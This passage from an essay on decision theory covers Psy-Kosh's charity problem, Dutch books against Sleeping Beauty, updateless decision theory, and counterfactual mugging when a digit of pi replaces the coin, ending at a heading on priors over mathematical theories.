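The same conflict can arise without any loss of memory. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory, described a case in which copies of one mind wake up in green or red rooms. A commenter called Psy-Kosh replied in *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* that the copies were unnecessary. Twenty ordinary people could each take one marble from a bucket of 20, without knowing whether it had held 18 green and 2 red or the reverse. Anyone who draws a green marble should be 90% confident that most of the marbles were green. Psy-Kosh concluded that if Yudkowsky's case was an argument against updating on one's own existence, it was an argument against Bayesian updating in general, at least for the logical coin that both versions used. Yudkowsky agreed that the two problems looked equivalent.

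*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives a simpler version with an ordinary coin. Ten people who all want to help a charity go into separate rooms. If the coin lands heads, the organizer makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider". If it lands tails, he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person only whether he or she is a decider, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. Otherwise it gets these amounts:

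| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) | Expected donation beforehand | Expected donation for a decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say yea | $100 | $1,000 | $550 | $910 |
| All say nay | $700 | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Before the toss, the ten should clearly agree to say nay. But then one of them learns that she is a decider. She had a 9/10 chance of becoming one on tails and a 1/10 chance on heads, so

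P(tails given decider) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Yea now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, so she wants to say yea. The other deciders can reason the same way, and if they do, the charity gets $150 less on average than it would have under the plan, even though everybody had the same goal and applied Bayes' theorem correctly.

The $910 is the correct expected donation given that she is a decider and that all the deciders say yea, although several people who commented on the problem thought it must be a miscalculation. But it leaves out the equally likely case in which she is not a decider. If she had learned this, her credence in tails would have been 0.1, and the expected donation from a unanimous yea would have been only $190. The average of $910 and $190 is $550. When she is not a decider, somebody else is, and that person finds the argument for yea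 as attractive as she would have.

Her calculation also assumes something about the other deciders. Let p be the probability that the other eight all say yea on tails if she does, and q the probability that they all say nay if she does. Then

value of yea = $10 + $900p, and value of nay = $70 + $630q.

If she is sure that the others will keep to the agreement whatever she does, yea is worth $10 and nay is worth $700, so she can be 90% confident of tails and still say nay. She is tempted to break the agreement when she takes her own choice as a sign of what the others will choose, so that p and q are both close to 1. If she expects the others to say yea whatever she does, she should say yea too, so a bad agreement would be as stable as a good one.

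### Betting against Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have mostly discussed the conflict through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she remembers nothing of Monday. Halfers hold that her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2, since she was certain to wake at least once. Thirders say 1/3, since only one of the three possible wakings happens on heads.

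The dispute continues. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, adds dreams to the story and argues that Beauty's credence in heads must fall below 1/2 when she learns that the researchers have woken her today. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers, partly by rejecting the decision theory that makes them exploitable.

That defense matters because Beauty's credence alone does not determine which bets she will accept. Under causal decision theory, she considers only what her present choice causes and treats her choice on any other day as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, she considers what to expect given that she makes this choice. She cannot tell one waking from the other, so if she accepts a bet now, she expects to accept it on the other day too.

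Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a Dutch strategy that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers in 2004. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet for $15 that pays $30 on tails. At each waking he sells her a bet for $10 that pays $20 on heads. She loses $5 either way: on heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. A causal halfer considers each bet fair, and will eagerly accept if the bookmaker improves the terms by a few cents. An evidential halfer refuses the waking bet because she expects to lose it twice on tails, which gives it an expected value of ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5.

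Ray Briggs showed in 2010 that evidential thirders are exploitable too. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), where EDT stands for evidential decision theory, describes the bets. With their adjustable margin set to $1, the Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and the waking bet loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. An evidential thirder values the waking bet at ⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × (2 × $6) = $1.67 and accepts. Together, the bets lose her $2 whether the coin lands heads (17 − 19) or tails (−14 + 6 + 6).

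Some combinations are safe because they count Beauty's wakings once, as she does when planning on Sunday. Let N be the number of wakings in a possible world and X the amount she gains there from each waking bet. On Sunday, the expected value of accepting at every waking is the sum of P(world) × N × X over the worlds. A causal thirder's credences are proportional to P(world) × N, and she multiplies them by X. An evidential halfer keeps P(world) as her credence and multiplies it by N × X. A causal halfer leaves N out, and an evidential thirder includes it twice. Briggs proved that the causal thirder and the evidential halfer are immune to Dutch books, on the implicit assumption that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes.

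Conitzer dropped this assumption. In his variant, the researchers wake Beauty on both days. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second decides whether Tuesday's room is gray or the opposite of Monday's color. If Beauty wakes in a white room, three possibilities remain, each with credence 1/3: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be gray, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Halfers and thirders can agree on this, since each possibility contains exactly one waking in a white room.

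The bookmaker first sells her a bet for $20 that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is gray. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a bet for $24 that pays $33 if the two rooms have opposite colors. If she accepts every bet, she always loses $2. If Tuesday's room is gray, she wins $22 on the first bet and loses $24 on the second. If the rooms have opposite colors, she loses $20 on the first bet and wins $9 on each of the two waking bets. A causal Beauty in a white room declines the waking bet because her expected gain is ⅔ × $9 − ⅓ × $24 = −$2. An evidential Beauty reasons that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one, because only the color differs. She therefore counts both wins, calculates an expected gain of ⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = $4, and accepts.

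The table shows what each waking bet is worth to each kind of Beauty, and what a policy of always accepting that bet is worth on Sunday.

| | Hitchcock's bet | Briggs's bet | Conitzer's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | $0 (accepts if sweetened) | −$6.50 | −$2 |
| Evidential halfer | −$5 | −$3.50 | +$4 (accepts) |
| Causal thirder | −$3.33 | −$2.33 | −$2 |
| Evidential thirder | −$10 | +$1.67 (accepts) | +$4 (accepts) |
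| Policy, valued on Sunday | −$5 | −$3.50 | −$3 |

Only the causal thirder refuses all three. The values she calculates are always two-thirds of the policy's value, because the bookmaker offers each waking bet one and a half times on average. By the plan's standard, the evidential Beauty in the white room makes much the same mistake as the decider who said yea. Beauty counts bets in black rooms, but only in worlds where she also sees a white room, and those are the worlds where the bets win. She leaves out the world with a black room and a gray one, where betting in black rooms would have lost her money, because she has seen white and that world is ruled out.

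An evidential reasoner could avoid the sure loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this hard to believe, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. He adds that the Dutch strategy needs to succeed in only one version of the case, so one could stipulate that a brain examination has shown that color doesn't affect Beauty's decisions. The strategy doesn't depend on amnesia either, since one can replace the white and black wakings with two like-minded women who share a bank account. Conitzer is more cautious about calling the pair irrational, because a sure loss for two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss for one.

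A Dutch strategy is also unfair if the bookmaker uses information that Beauty lacks. For example, he could exploit a thirder by selling her a $15 bet on Sunday that pays $30 on heads, and a $20 bet on Monday that pays $30 on tails. She would lose $5 whatever happened. But he must know that it is Monday, since otherwise he might sell the second bet twice if the coin landed tails, and lose money. The three strategies in the table pass this test, because a bookmaker who slept when Beauty slept and forgot what she forgot could still carry them out.

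The causal thirder's success has limits too. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that under causal decision theory a thirder always maximizes her expected total payout if the decision problem is additive, which roughly means that each choice adds its own amount to the total. The charity problem is not additive, because nine choices produce a single donation. A decider who updates and reasons causally may end up with either the good agreement or the bad one, depending on what she expects the others to do.

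### Restoring the plan

Wei Dai's answer was to stop updating. His *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats a decision as the output of a program whose input is everything the agent remembers and perceives. The program finds every place in the worlds the agent cares about where it would receive the same input, and works out what would happen if it returned a given output in all those places. It then picks the output with the highest expected utility under its original probabilities, without using the input to rule out any worlds. A world where the output makes no difference adds the same amount to every option's expected utility, so the program can ignore that world without setting its probability to zero.

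To show that the procedure can reproduce ordinary Bayesian reasoning, Dai imagines an agent that must predict the color of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. The best policy is to report the proportion of red balls that remain, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after a red ball, as conditionalization requires. In the charity problem, if all ten people run the same program, it receives the message "you are a decider" once on heads and nine times on tails. Returning yea is worth $550 and returning nay is worth $700, so the program returns nay. Dai leaves open how the program should judge the consequences of its output when it cannot work them out, and assumes for now that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" does it.

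*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* requires an answer to identify the error in the reasoning for yea, not just to note that an updateless agent says nay. Some replies attribute the error to how much responsibility a decider takes for the outcome. On tails she is one of nine deciders, so she should count only a ninth of the donation. Yea is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. Dividing by nine restores the plan because it cancels the factor of nine by which updating raised the odds of tails. Halving the $18 in Conitzer's white room has the same effect, so Beauty refuses the bet.

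It is harder to say why she should divide. If the organizer gave each decider an equal share to donate, the division would describe the payoffs. Under the actual rules, any one of nine deciders can reduce a $1,000 donation to nothing, so when the others say yea, the whole $1,000 depends on her. Dividing is also not always the right correction. An evidential halfer who divided would value Hitchcock's waking bet at $0, and a bookmaker could exploit her again. The rule works only when one already knows, from the plan, that updating has counted the other deciders once too often.

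Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids the question of Beauty's credence altogether. He uses only the probabilities that an outside observer would assign, together with principles of choice. The most important principle is that an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her later self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. He then asks what Beauty should pay, at each waking, for a coupon worth £1 on tails. If she cares about the total gain of all her wakings, a price of x gives her

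½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

and she should buy below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she regards her wakings as different people and cares about their average gain, the sum is ½(1 − x) + ½(−x) = ½ − x, and she should buy only below £1/2, as a halfer would. A selfish Beauty may behave in either way, depending on which other selves she counts as herself. Armstrong concludes that betting arguments for thirding rely on unstated assumptions about how much Beauty cares about her other wakings.

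To cover agents who are similar but not identical, Armstrong introduces "self-confirming linkings". A linking is a restriction on the decisions that two agents might jointly make, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For example, two like-minded agents who both believe that they will choose alike will reason alike, and so choose alike. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because they would still reason alike and make the same choice. An agent who follows Armstrong's theory accepts any self-confirming linking with other agents who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility given that linking. The ten people in the charity problem could cooperate on this basis without being copies of one another. Armstrong claims only that agents who follow the theory can obtain certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.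 His principle of commitment also assumes much of what is in dispute, since someone who doubts that an earlier plan binds a later self will not accept that Beauty must act on Monday as she would have decided on Sunday.

### DiGiovanni's defense of updating

DiGiovanni has this doubt, and defends the evidential thirder whom Briggs's bets exploit. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking the Sunday bet and refusing the waking bets, which avoids the sure loss. If she cannot, she has to decide when she wakes. She then considers tails twice as likely as heads and expects to act the same way at any other waking, so she values accepting the waking bet at $1.67, whether or not she took the Sunday bet. On DiGiovanni's view, the sure loss from taking both bets does not make this choice a mistake, because she can no longer choose between policies. He cites Brian Hedden's defense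 of "time-slice rationality" (2015) as a precedent.

He also objects to choosing credences in order to bet safely. Anyone who did so would have to be a halfer if she accepted evidential decision theory and a thirder if she accepted causal decision theory, and would have to adjust her credence in heads if she became unsure which theory was right. Her credence would also depend on whether she was selfish. He knows of no other subject where beliefs about the world should depend on such things. He also argues that thirding has an independent rationale if one was more likely to exist in a world with more observers.

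Refusing to update does not guarantee agreement with the plan either. DiGiovanni imagines a coin toss that gives a red jacket to one of ten people on heads and to all ten on tails. Each person in a red jacket can accept a bet that wins, say, $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose one of them cares only about her own money. If she does not update on her jacket, the bet seems to be worth ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2. But before the toss she had only a 1/20 chance of winning the $5 and a 1/2 chance of losing the $1, so a policy of accepting was worth −$0.25. Updating would have lowered her credence in heads to 1/11 and led her to refuse. This is a good reply to the claim that only updating can conflict with the plan, but it is not an objection to updateless choice, which evaluates the policy directly.

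One commenter compares the evidential thirder to a painter who hears that purple can be made by adding red either before or after blue, and so adds red twice. Beauty, he argues, can count her extra waking in her credences or in her payoffs, but should not do both. The arithmetic supports him if the aim is to match the Sunday plan. DiGiovanni replies that this is not his own aim, and that credences and decision rules serve different purposes. Another commenter points out that agents who can modify themselves will tend to become updateless, so even if updating is correct, hardly any agents will do it in the long run. DiGiovanni does not find this strange, because those agents were bound by their predecessors and he was not. The commenter then asks why DiGiovanni should not act as though he had bound himself at fifteen, since he would have done so had he known about the idea. DiGiovanni answers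 that his failure to do so is not a mistake from his current perspective.

His position is consistent, but if the people in the charity problem are evidential reasoners who follow his advice and cannot bind themselves, the charity they all support will get $150 less on average. This happens even though the ten people actually met beforehand, still want the same thing, and could each have predicted that updating would tempt them to say yea.

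### What the argument must assume

The argument that updating leads to dynamic inconsistency needs the following premises.

1. The agent conditionalizes on a fact about her own position, and that fact is more likely on one outcome than on the other.
2. She takes her choice as evidence of what she or others choose elsewhere, even where their information differs from hers. (Causal halfers, who fall to Hitchcock's bets, are an exception.)
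3. She counts the whole of the linked payoff, however many choices helped to produce it.
4. Everyone whose choices matter wants the same thing, and values a gain to the others as much as a gain to herself.
5. She cannot bind herself beforehand, or has not done so.
6. Whoever offers the choices uses no information that she lacks.
7. There was an earlier standpoint from which to rank the policies, and that ranking is still the right standard for judging her choice after she has learned more.
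8. The outcome that did not happen still counts in that ranking, which is harder to maintain for a digit of pi than for a coin.

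## Replacing the coin with a digit of pi (2009 to 2012)

The arithmetic of the charity problem stays the same if a digit of pi replaces the coin. Suppose the organizer looks up the 87,653rd digit of pi, which none of the ten people has calculated, and appoints one decider if it is even and nine if it is odd. Everyone starts with a credence of 0.5 in "odd". Someone who learns that she is a decider raises it to 0.9, as she did for tails, and is just as tempted to break the agreement and say "yea".

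She has learned something about mathematics from a message about her own role. *Forcing Anthropics* describes a more extreme case. Depending on a binary digit of pi, someone creates either a billion copies of you in green rooms and one in a red room, or one in a green room and a billion in red rooms. A copy that wakes in a red room and updates on the room's color will favor the second outcome by a billion to one, becoming almost certain of the digit without doing any arithmetic. We do much the same when we trust a calculator, whose display is good evidence because calculators usually show the right digit.

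Yudkowsky's case of the green and red rooms, which prompted *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, already used a binary digit of pi. Depending on the digit, 18 copies were in green rooms and 2 in red, or the reverse. The copies in green rooms could agree to give $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red one. The expected value of agreeing was −$20 beforehand and +$5.60 for a copy that had seen green and updated. When a commenter remarked that it seemed irrelevant whether the uncertainty was logical, Psy-Kosh agreed and said he had kept the logical uncertainty only to match Yudkowsky's case.

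Another commenter suspected that it did matter. If the coin is quantum and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, both outcomes occur, forty copies exist, and the −$20 reflects gains and losses to real people. With a digit of pi, only twenty copies exist.

But the case for keeping to the plan does not depend on the other twenty. A decider in the charity problem knows that she is a decider, but not whether the digit is odd or even. If she could calculate the digit, the conflict would disappear. The deciders would say yea when it was odd and nay when it was even, and the expected donation would be (0.5 × $1,000) + (0.5 × $700) = $850, which is better than the plan. Partial evidence about the digit leads the group astray. In a harder case, knowing the digit outright causes the trouble.

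### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov invented such a case, at first with a coin, on the forum where Dai and Yudkowsky also wrote. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what anyone would do, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950, like the successor program's bet on the digit, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, but now that the coin has landed tails, paying only costs you $100.

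Nesov ruled out three easy ways to resolve the problem. You could not have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay, because you first heard of the game after the coin had landed. You will never meet Omega again. He also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in almost every branch of a many-worlds universe, so almost no other version of you collects the $10,000.

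One commenter argued for paying by imagining that Omega instead says the coin landed heads and you get nothing because you would have refused on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about a third. The $4,950 value therefore depends on taking the problem exactly as stated.

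In the Sleeping Beauty cases, a causal thirder could update and still keep to the plan. No such combination works here, because once someone is certain of tails, paying brings her nothing, whether she considers what her choice causes or what it indicates. But refusing does not expose her to a sure loss. She ends up with $0 on either outcome and has only missed a very good gamble.

### Omega edits a program

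Later in 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin toss with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An odd digit replaces heads and an even digit replaces tails. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $100.

Earlier that year, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* had raised the question of where the 0.5 used to calculate the $4,950 comes from. For a coin, one can answer that each outcome had a probability of 0.5 until Omega tossed it. The digit of pi was always fixed, so the 0.5 describes only the uncertainty of a reasoner who has not calculated it.

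It is also less clear what Omega is predicting. Nesov explains this with the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. Since it is odd, Omega has to decide whether to hand over $10,000. A cunning program might follow the rule "if the digit is odd, give $100". The digit is odd, so the program does give $100. To find out what it would do if the digit were even, Omega replaces the program's test for an odd digit with the constant "false" and runs the result. The edited program, "if false, give $100", gives nothing, so Omega keeps the $10,000.

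The edited program is an ordinary program that differs from the original in one place, so it contains no contradiction. Nesov thinks we make the same kind of edit when we ask what someone would have done if a coin had landed the other way, since we keep the person's mind as it was and change only what it registers about the coin. He therefore rejects the intuition that the coin could have landed either way while the digit could not. He also suggests treating the position of the digit as random. Omega can then find out what the program does with an even digit by changing the position from 10,001 to 10,000 and letting the program calculate correctly. This avoids false arithmetic but reintroduces an ordinary chance event.

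The hard part is finding the right place to edit the program, because a mathematical fact may be built into it in many places, whereas a coin toss enters as a single input. Dai asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. The multiplication method taught in school would give 38, but a program that multiplies in binary need not use that fact. Nesov replied that the question is meaningless until one locates "3 × 3" in a particular system. He thought that for the digit, the problem statement shows where to look, because Omega's question is about whatever the program uses to work out the parity.

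### The successor argument

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks instead what a designer should build. Its argument, which lies behind the opening example of the successor program, has five steps:

1. A good decision theory does whatever it would have committed itself to doing.
2. Making a commitment can be modeled as writing a successor program.
3. The designer cannot calculate the digit, the successor can, and the designer receives whatever the successor wins or loses.
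4. The only thing the designer has to settle is whether the successor pays when asked.
5. Settling this amounts to accepting or refusing the $10,000 bet on the digit, which a designer with a credence of 0.5 accepts.

The successor must then pay even if it finds the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. The post concludes that an updateless agent would need a "logical prior", a credence function over mathematical statements that it holds before doing the relevant computations. The agent would keep acting on this prior forever, as though it cared about impossible worlds in proportion to the credences it first gave them.

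Nesov questioned the fourth step, because a designer can write a successor that calculates the digit and acts on the result. The answer was that Omega asks for money only when the digit is even, so the successor already learns from the request what it would learn from the calculation. Nesov accepted that the only decision left was whether the successor should pay when asked, but thought the designer should make it refuse.

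That is hard to defend if the designer is willing to bet on digits at all. Refusing means turning down a gamble with an expected value of $4,950 by the designer's own credences, when the designer has no information that counts against it. The argument might show only that it is weird to represent logical uncertainty by probabilities, as its author allowed, but the previous sections give good reasons for doing so.

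The first step is more doubtful. Without it, the argument applies to what we should build, but not to a reasoner who knows the digit and wasn't built with this bet in mind. A commenter on the post writes that a logical prior is very likely the right answer for what kind of AI to write, but that the question of what decision theory to follow oneself seems much harder.

### Does Omega's question have an answer?

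A commenter called jacobt objected that the logical version is not well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out whether the successor would have paid had it verified that the digit was even. But a successor that verified the digit would have found it odd. One could ask what the successor would do if its calculation malfunctioned, but then the case is about whether it should trust its own arithmetic.

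One reply is that when Omega can prove two conflicting statements about what the successor would do, it should believe the one with the shorter proof. In ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the successor pays" and "if the digit is even, the successor refuses". If the successor pays whenever Omega asks, the first proof takes a few lines and needs only the successor's program. The second requires calculating the digit to show that it is odd, then deriving the refusal from the contradiction.

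Dai doubted this. The digit's parity might have a very short proof while the successor's behavior has no short proof, and he saw no reason why an agent willing to pay should lose $10,000 because of that difference. The response was that a logical coin has to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent, since otherwise the designer would have known the answer and had no reason to make the bet. This restricts the argument to such coins and leaves the rule about proofs unsupported in other cases.

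In 2009 Dai had proposed a simpler repair, in which Omega calculates what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even. Any program produces some output when it receives that message, whether or not it is true, and the same goes for a message about a coin. Dai argued that if Omega instead tries to judge what you would do if the digit *were* even, the answer depends on arbitrary details of how Omega is written. Anyone who knew those details would rewrite their own program to suit them, so there is no decision procedure that they would keep unchanged in every problem of this kind.

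This repair makes the case well defined but changes what Omega rewards. A successor that hears "the digit is even", checks, and finds that it is odd may conclude that Omega is lying and refuse to pay. To win the $10,000, it has to be disposed to pay anyway. A purpose-built successor loses no money by having this disposition, because an honest Omega never asks for money when the digit is odd.

In another comment, Dai pointed out that if Omega predicts by running an edited copy of the agent, the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. When its calculation returns "even", either the digit is even, or it is odd and Omega has altered the calculation. Paying loses $100 in the first situation and wins $10,000 in the second, so if the agent thinks the two equally likely, it faces the original bet again. It can pay without supposing that a truth of mathematics might have been false.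 But this makes the mugging an anthropic case, in which the agent is unsure which of two positions it occupies, and the argument fails if Omega predicts without running a copy.

The problem also arises without Omega, as in a card game that a commenter brought up in 2020. Alice receives a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his honest probability that it is high. Suppose, using invented figures, that Alice loses $100 times the square of that probability. If she shows her low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses $0 on a low card and $100 on a high one, which averages $50. If she never shows a card, Bob stays at 0.5 and she loses $25 each time. The better plan therefore requires her to hide a low card, although showing it would save her $25. If the card were dealt by a pseudorandom number generator whose output neither player could predict, their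 uncertainty would be logical and Alice would face the same conflict. Bob would only have to consider Alice's strategy and would need no theory about what happens if arithmetic is different.

### From a distant digit to zero

Dai also asked whether Nesov would still pay if "the 10,000th digit of pi" became "the 10,000th positive integer", "the smallest non-negative integer" or "0". The difficulty of the calculation cannot distinguish these cases from Nesov's, because in his case you already know the digit when you decide. But if you ought to pay in every case, Omega must somehow work out what you would do if 0 were odd.

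Nesov answered that the two cases differ in degree. What a mind knows about a distant digit comes from one procedure and affects little else, so the edit is easy to imagine. Whether a small number is even is involved in far more of what the mind does, so changing it would be difficult and very unintuitive. He still trusted the general principle over the intuition that the change is impossible.

The successor argument gives a clearer cutoff, which is what the designer knew when it wrote the program. A designer who knows that 0 is even will not accept a bet that pays only if 0 is odd, so it will not write a successor that pays in that case. This is workable but a little awkward, since two successors with identical knowledge could have different obligations because one designer thought for a minute longer.

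A reasoner without a designer has to find the line in its own past. In the original mugging, you knew nothing of the deal before the toss, but you would have given heads a credence of 0.5 at that time. Similarly, you were uncertain about a digit of pi until you calculated it, so DiGiovanni's objection about the missing earlier self applies only to facts like 1 + 1 = 2. One could invent an ignorant earlier self for those facts, but that requires deciding how ignorant it was and what credences it had, which is a separate problem.

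### Learning which worlds there are

By 2012 Nesov had found a deeper reason to distinguish the digit from the coin. An updateless agent evaluates its policy over a fixed collection of possible worlds. If it opens a box and finds it empty, it learns that it is in a world with an empty box, but the worlds with a full box stay in the collection, and the policy's results there still count. Calculating a digit of pi tells the agent about the collection itself, because every working calculator shows the same digit in every world, so it may show that some of the worlds were never in the collection. On this view, the heads world keeps its value after the coin lands tails, but the world where the digit is odd has no value once the agent knows that the digit is even. Nesov tentatively concluded that the agent should not pay. He added that before the calculation, the agent could foresee how it would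 value each policy after either result, and he did not know how it should balance those valuations.

A commenter replied that the two kinds of ignorance are interchangeable. Suppose the combination to a safe is the answer to a mathematical problem, and the safe contains some ordinary fact. Someone who cannot open the safe is ignorant of both the answer and the fact in the same way. This supports giving both the same credences, but Nesov could agree with that, because his objection is about how to value a policy afterwards.

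Determinism makes it even harder to treat the coin and the digit differently. If the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe fixed the toss, it could only have landed tails. Nesov's stipulations about the coin also left almost no branch of reality in which anyone receives the $10,000. A person who pays under these conditions is already giving weight to a world that does not exist. One can still describe, without contradiction, a world with a different initial state in which the coin lands heads, but not a world in which an even digit of pi is odd. Whether that difference matters depends on why one would pay for the coin. If the reason is that the policy was best by one's credences at the time, the digit is no different, because those credences gave 0.5 to "odd". If the reason is that a genuinely possible version of oneself benefits, it does not apply to the digit.

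One argument for paying appeals to other digits of pi instead of the impossible world. About half the digits are odd, so an agent that always pays will make money in the actual world if Omega plays often enough. For example, if it played once with the 10,000th digit and once with the 10,001st, it would lose $100 and win $10,000. Nesov objected that this is a different problem, because one policy has to cover many digits. He argued that an agent can pay in that problem and still refuse in a game it knows to be unique. He is right about the thought experiment, but a designer would seldom write a successor to play Omega on only one digit.

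How Omega chose the digit also matters, because an Omega that knows pi could search for an even digit and collect $100 every time. Nesov replied that Omega is not trying to win and decides to play without regard to the parity. A coin toss ensures this if Omega offers the game however the coin lands, but with a digit we have to assume it separately. The natural way to guarantee it is to pick the digit's position at random, which again makes the digit more like a coin.

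### Paperclips and staples

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai 2012) replaced the prediction with a trade. You wake up as an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Omega tells you that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and you check that it is. Because the digit is odd, Omega has given you control of the universe. If it had been even, control would have gone to an agent that cares only about staples.

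| | Digit odd | Digit even |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets control | paperclip agent | staple agent |
| Paperclips the universe could yield | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Staples it could yield instead | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

The staple agent now asks you to hand over control. It points out that before either of you knew the digit, you would both have agreed that the winner should give control to the loser. That agreement would have given you an expected ½ × 10²⁰ paperclips instead of ½ × 10¹⁰. Dai asks whether such reasoning also obliges you to honor the deal you would have made if you hadn't known that 1 + 1 = 2.

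The two agents want entirely different things, so the conflict between planning and updating does not require a shared goal. One can also state the problem without specifying what Omega predicts, but trying to solve it brings back the awkward counterfactual. Handing over control makes sense only if the staple agent would have done the same in the even case, and that case is impossible.

Nesov first argued that you should keep control. Agents that coordinate can use any knowledge they have in common, and you and the staple agent both know the digit, so it has nothing to offer you. Dai then asked what you would do if Omega described the arrangement before revealing the digit and let you modify yourself. It seems clear that you should become an agent that hands over control. Nesov noticed that his own answer had the strange consequence that learning the digit makes the prospects worse whatever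 the digit turns out to be. I. J. Good's theorem does not exclude this, because the agreement, like the $10,000 bet, falls outside its assumptions. Nesov changed his mind several times in the discussion and finally said he did not know the right decision. Dai said he was in a similar state.

Dai's practical example was two people negotiating over the goals of an AI they are building together. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, although the weights will probably look wrong once they know what the system can do. Or they could have the system work out a fair bargain later, when it knows more. But they may be able to agree now only because neither knows who will have the stronger position.

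### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In ordinary counterfactual mugging, someone who pays never sees any benefit, but in a variant discussed in 2020 they can. Omega tells you whether the digit is even or odd and asks for $100 in either case. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid if it had told you the opposite.

| Policy | Result if even | Result if odd | Average |
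|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only if told "even" | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only if told "odd" | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays does better than someone who never pays, whatever the digit is. But if you treat your response to the other message as fixed, refusing always saves you $100. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, since each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

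Supporters of the variant took it to show that an agent goes wrong if it considers only the outcome it knows to be actual, and that it should therefore pay in the original mugging too. A critic replied that the two cases give different reasons for paying. In the variant, if you expect to respond the same way to either message, paying is a sign that you will receive $10,000 in the real world, so an evidential reasoner can fully update and still pay purely for its own benefit. In the original mugging, the person who pays receives nothing. One suggested repair was to charge $200 for one parity and $100 for the other, so that you might respond differently to the two messages and would have to consider the whole policy. This weakens the evidential reason for paying, but the critic's point stands because any $10,000 payment still arrives in the actual world. The variant does answer one objection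 to the logical version, because it shows that what you would do on hearing a false statement about pi can affect what you actually receive.

### Which premises carry over

When a digit of pi replaces the coin in the charity problem, the inconsistency argument requires only one new assumption, that the organizer did not choose the digit's position for its parity. The decider still updates on her own role, treats her choice as a sign of what the others will do, shares the others' goals and counts the whole donation. All ten people were uncertain of the digit when they made the plan. One outcome is impossible, but this causes no special difficulty because nobody in the rooms knows which one. Anyone who accepts the argument for the coin should accept it here.

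Counterfactual mugging needs fewer premises. It involves no other deciders, so it does not depend on how similar people choose or share responsibility, and the conflict affects causal and evidential reasoners alike. But two of the remaining premises must be stronger. The ranking that the agent made in ignorance must still be the right standard after it knows the answer, and that ranking must count $10,000 that the agent could have received only if a contradiction were true. Neither premise is a problem for a designer writing a successor, because the designer chooses while both parities still seem possible to it. But a reasoner that calculates the digit and then meets Omega needs the same reason for keeping to an old plan that it would need with a coin, and a further reason to care about a case that it now knows to be impossible.

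None of this counts against conditionalization itself, because the successor can be certain that the digit is even and still pay. But a designer who wants a successor to behave this way for mathematics in general needs early credences for every mathematical statement on which a bargain might someday depend, not just a credence of 0.5 in one digit.

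## Priors over mathematical theories (2012 to 2015)

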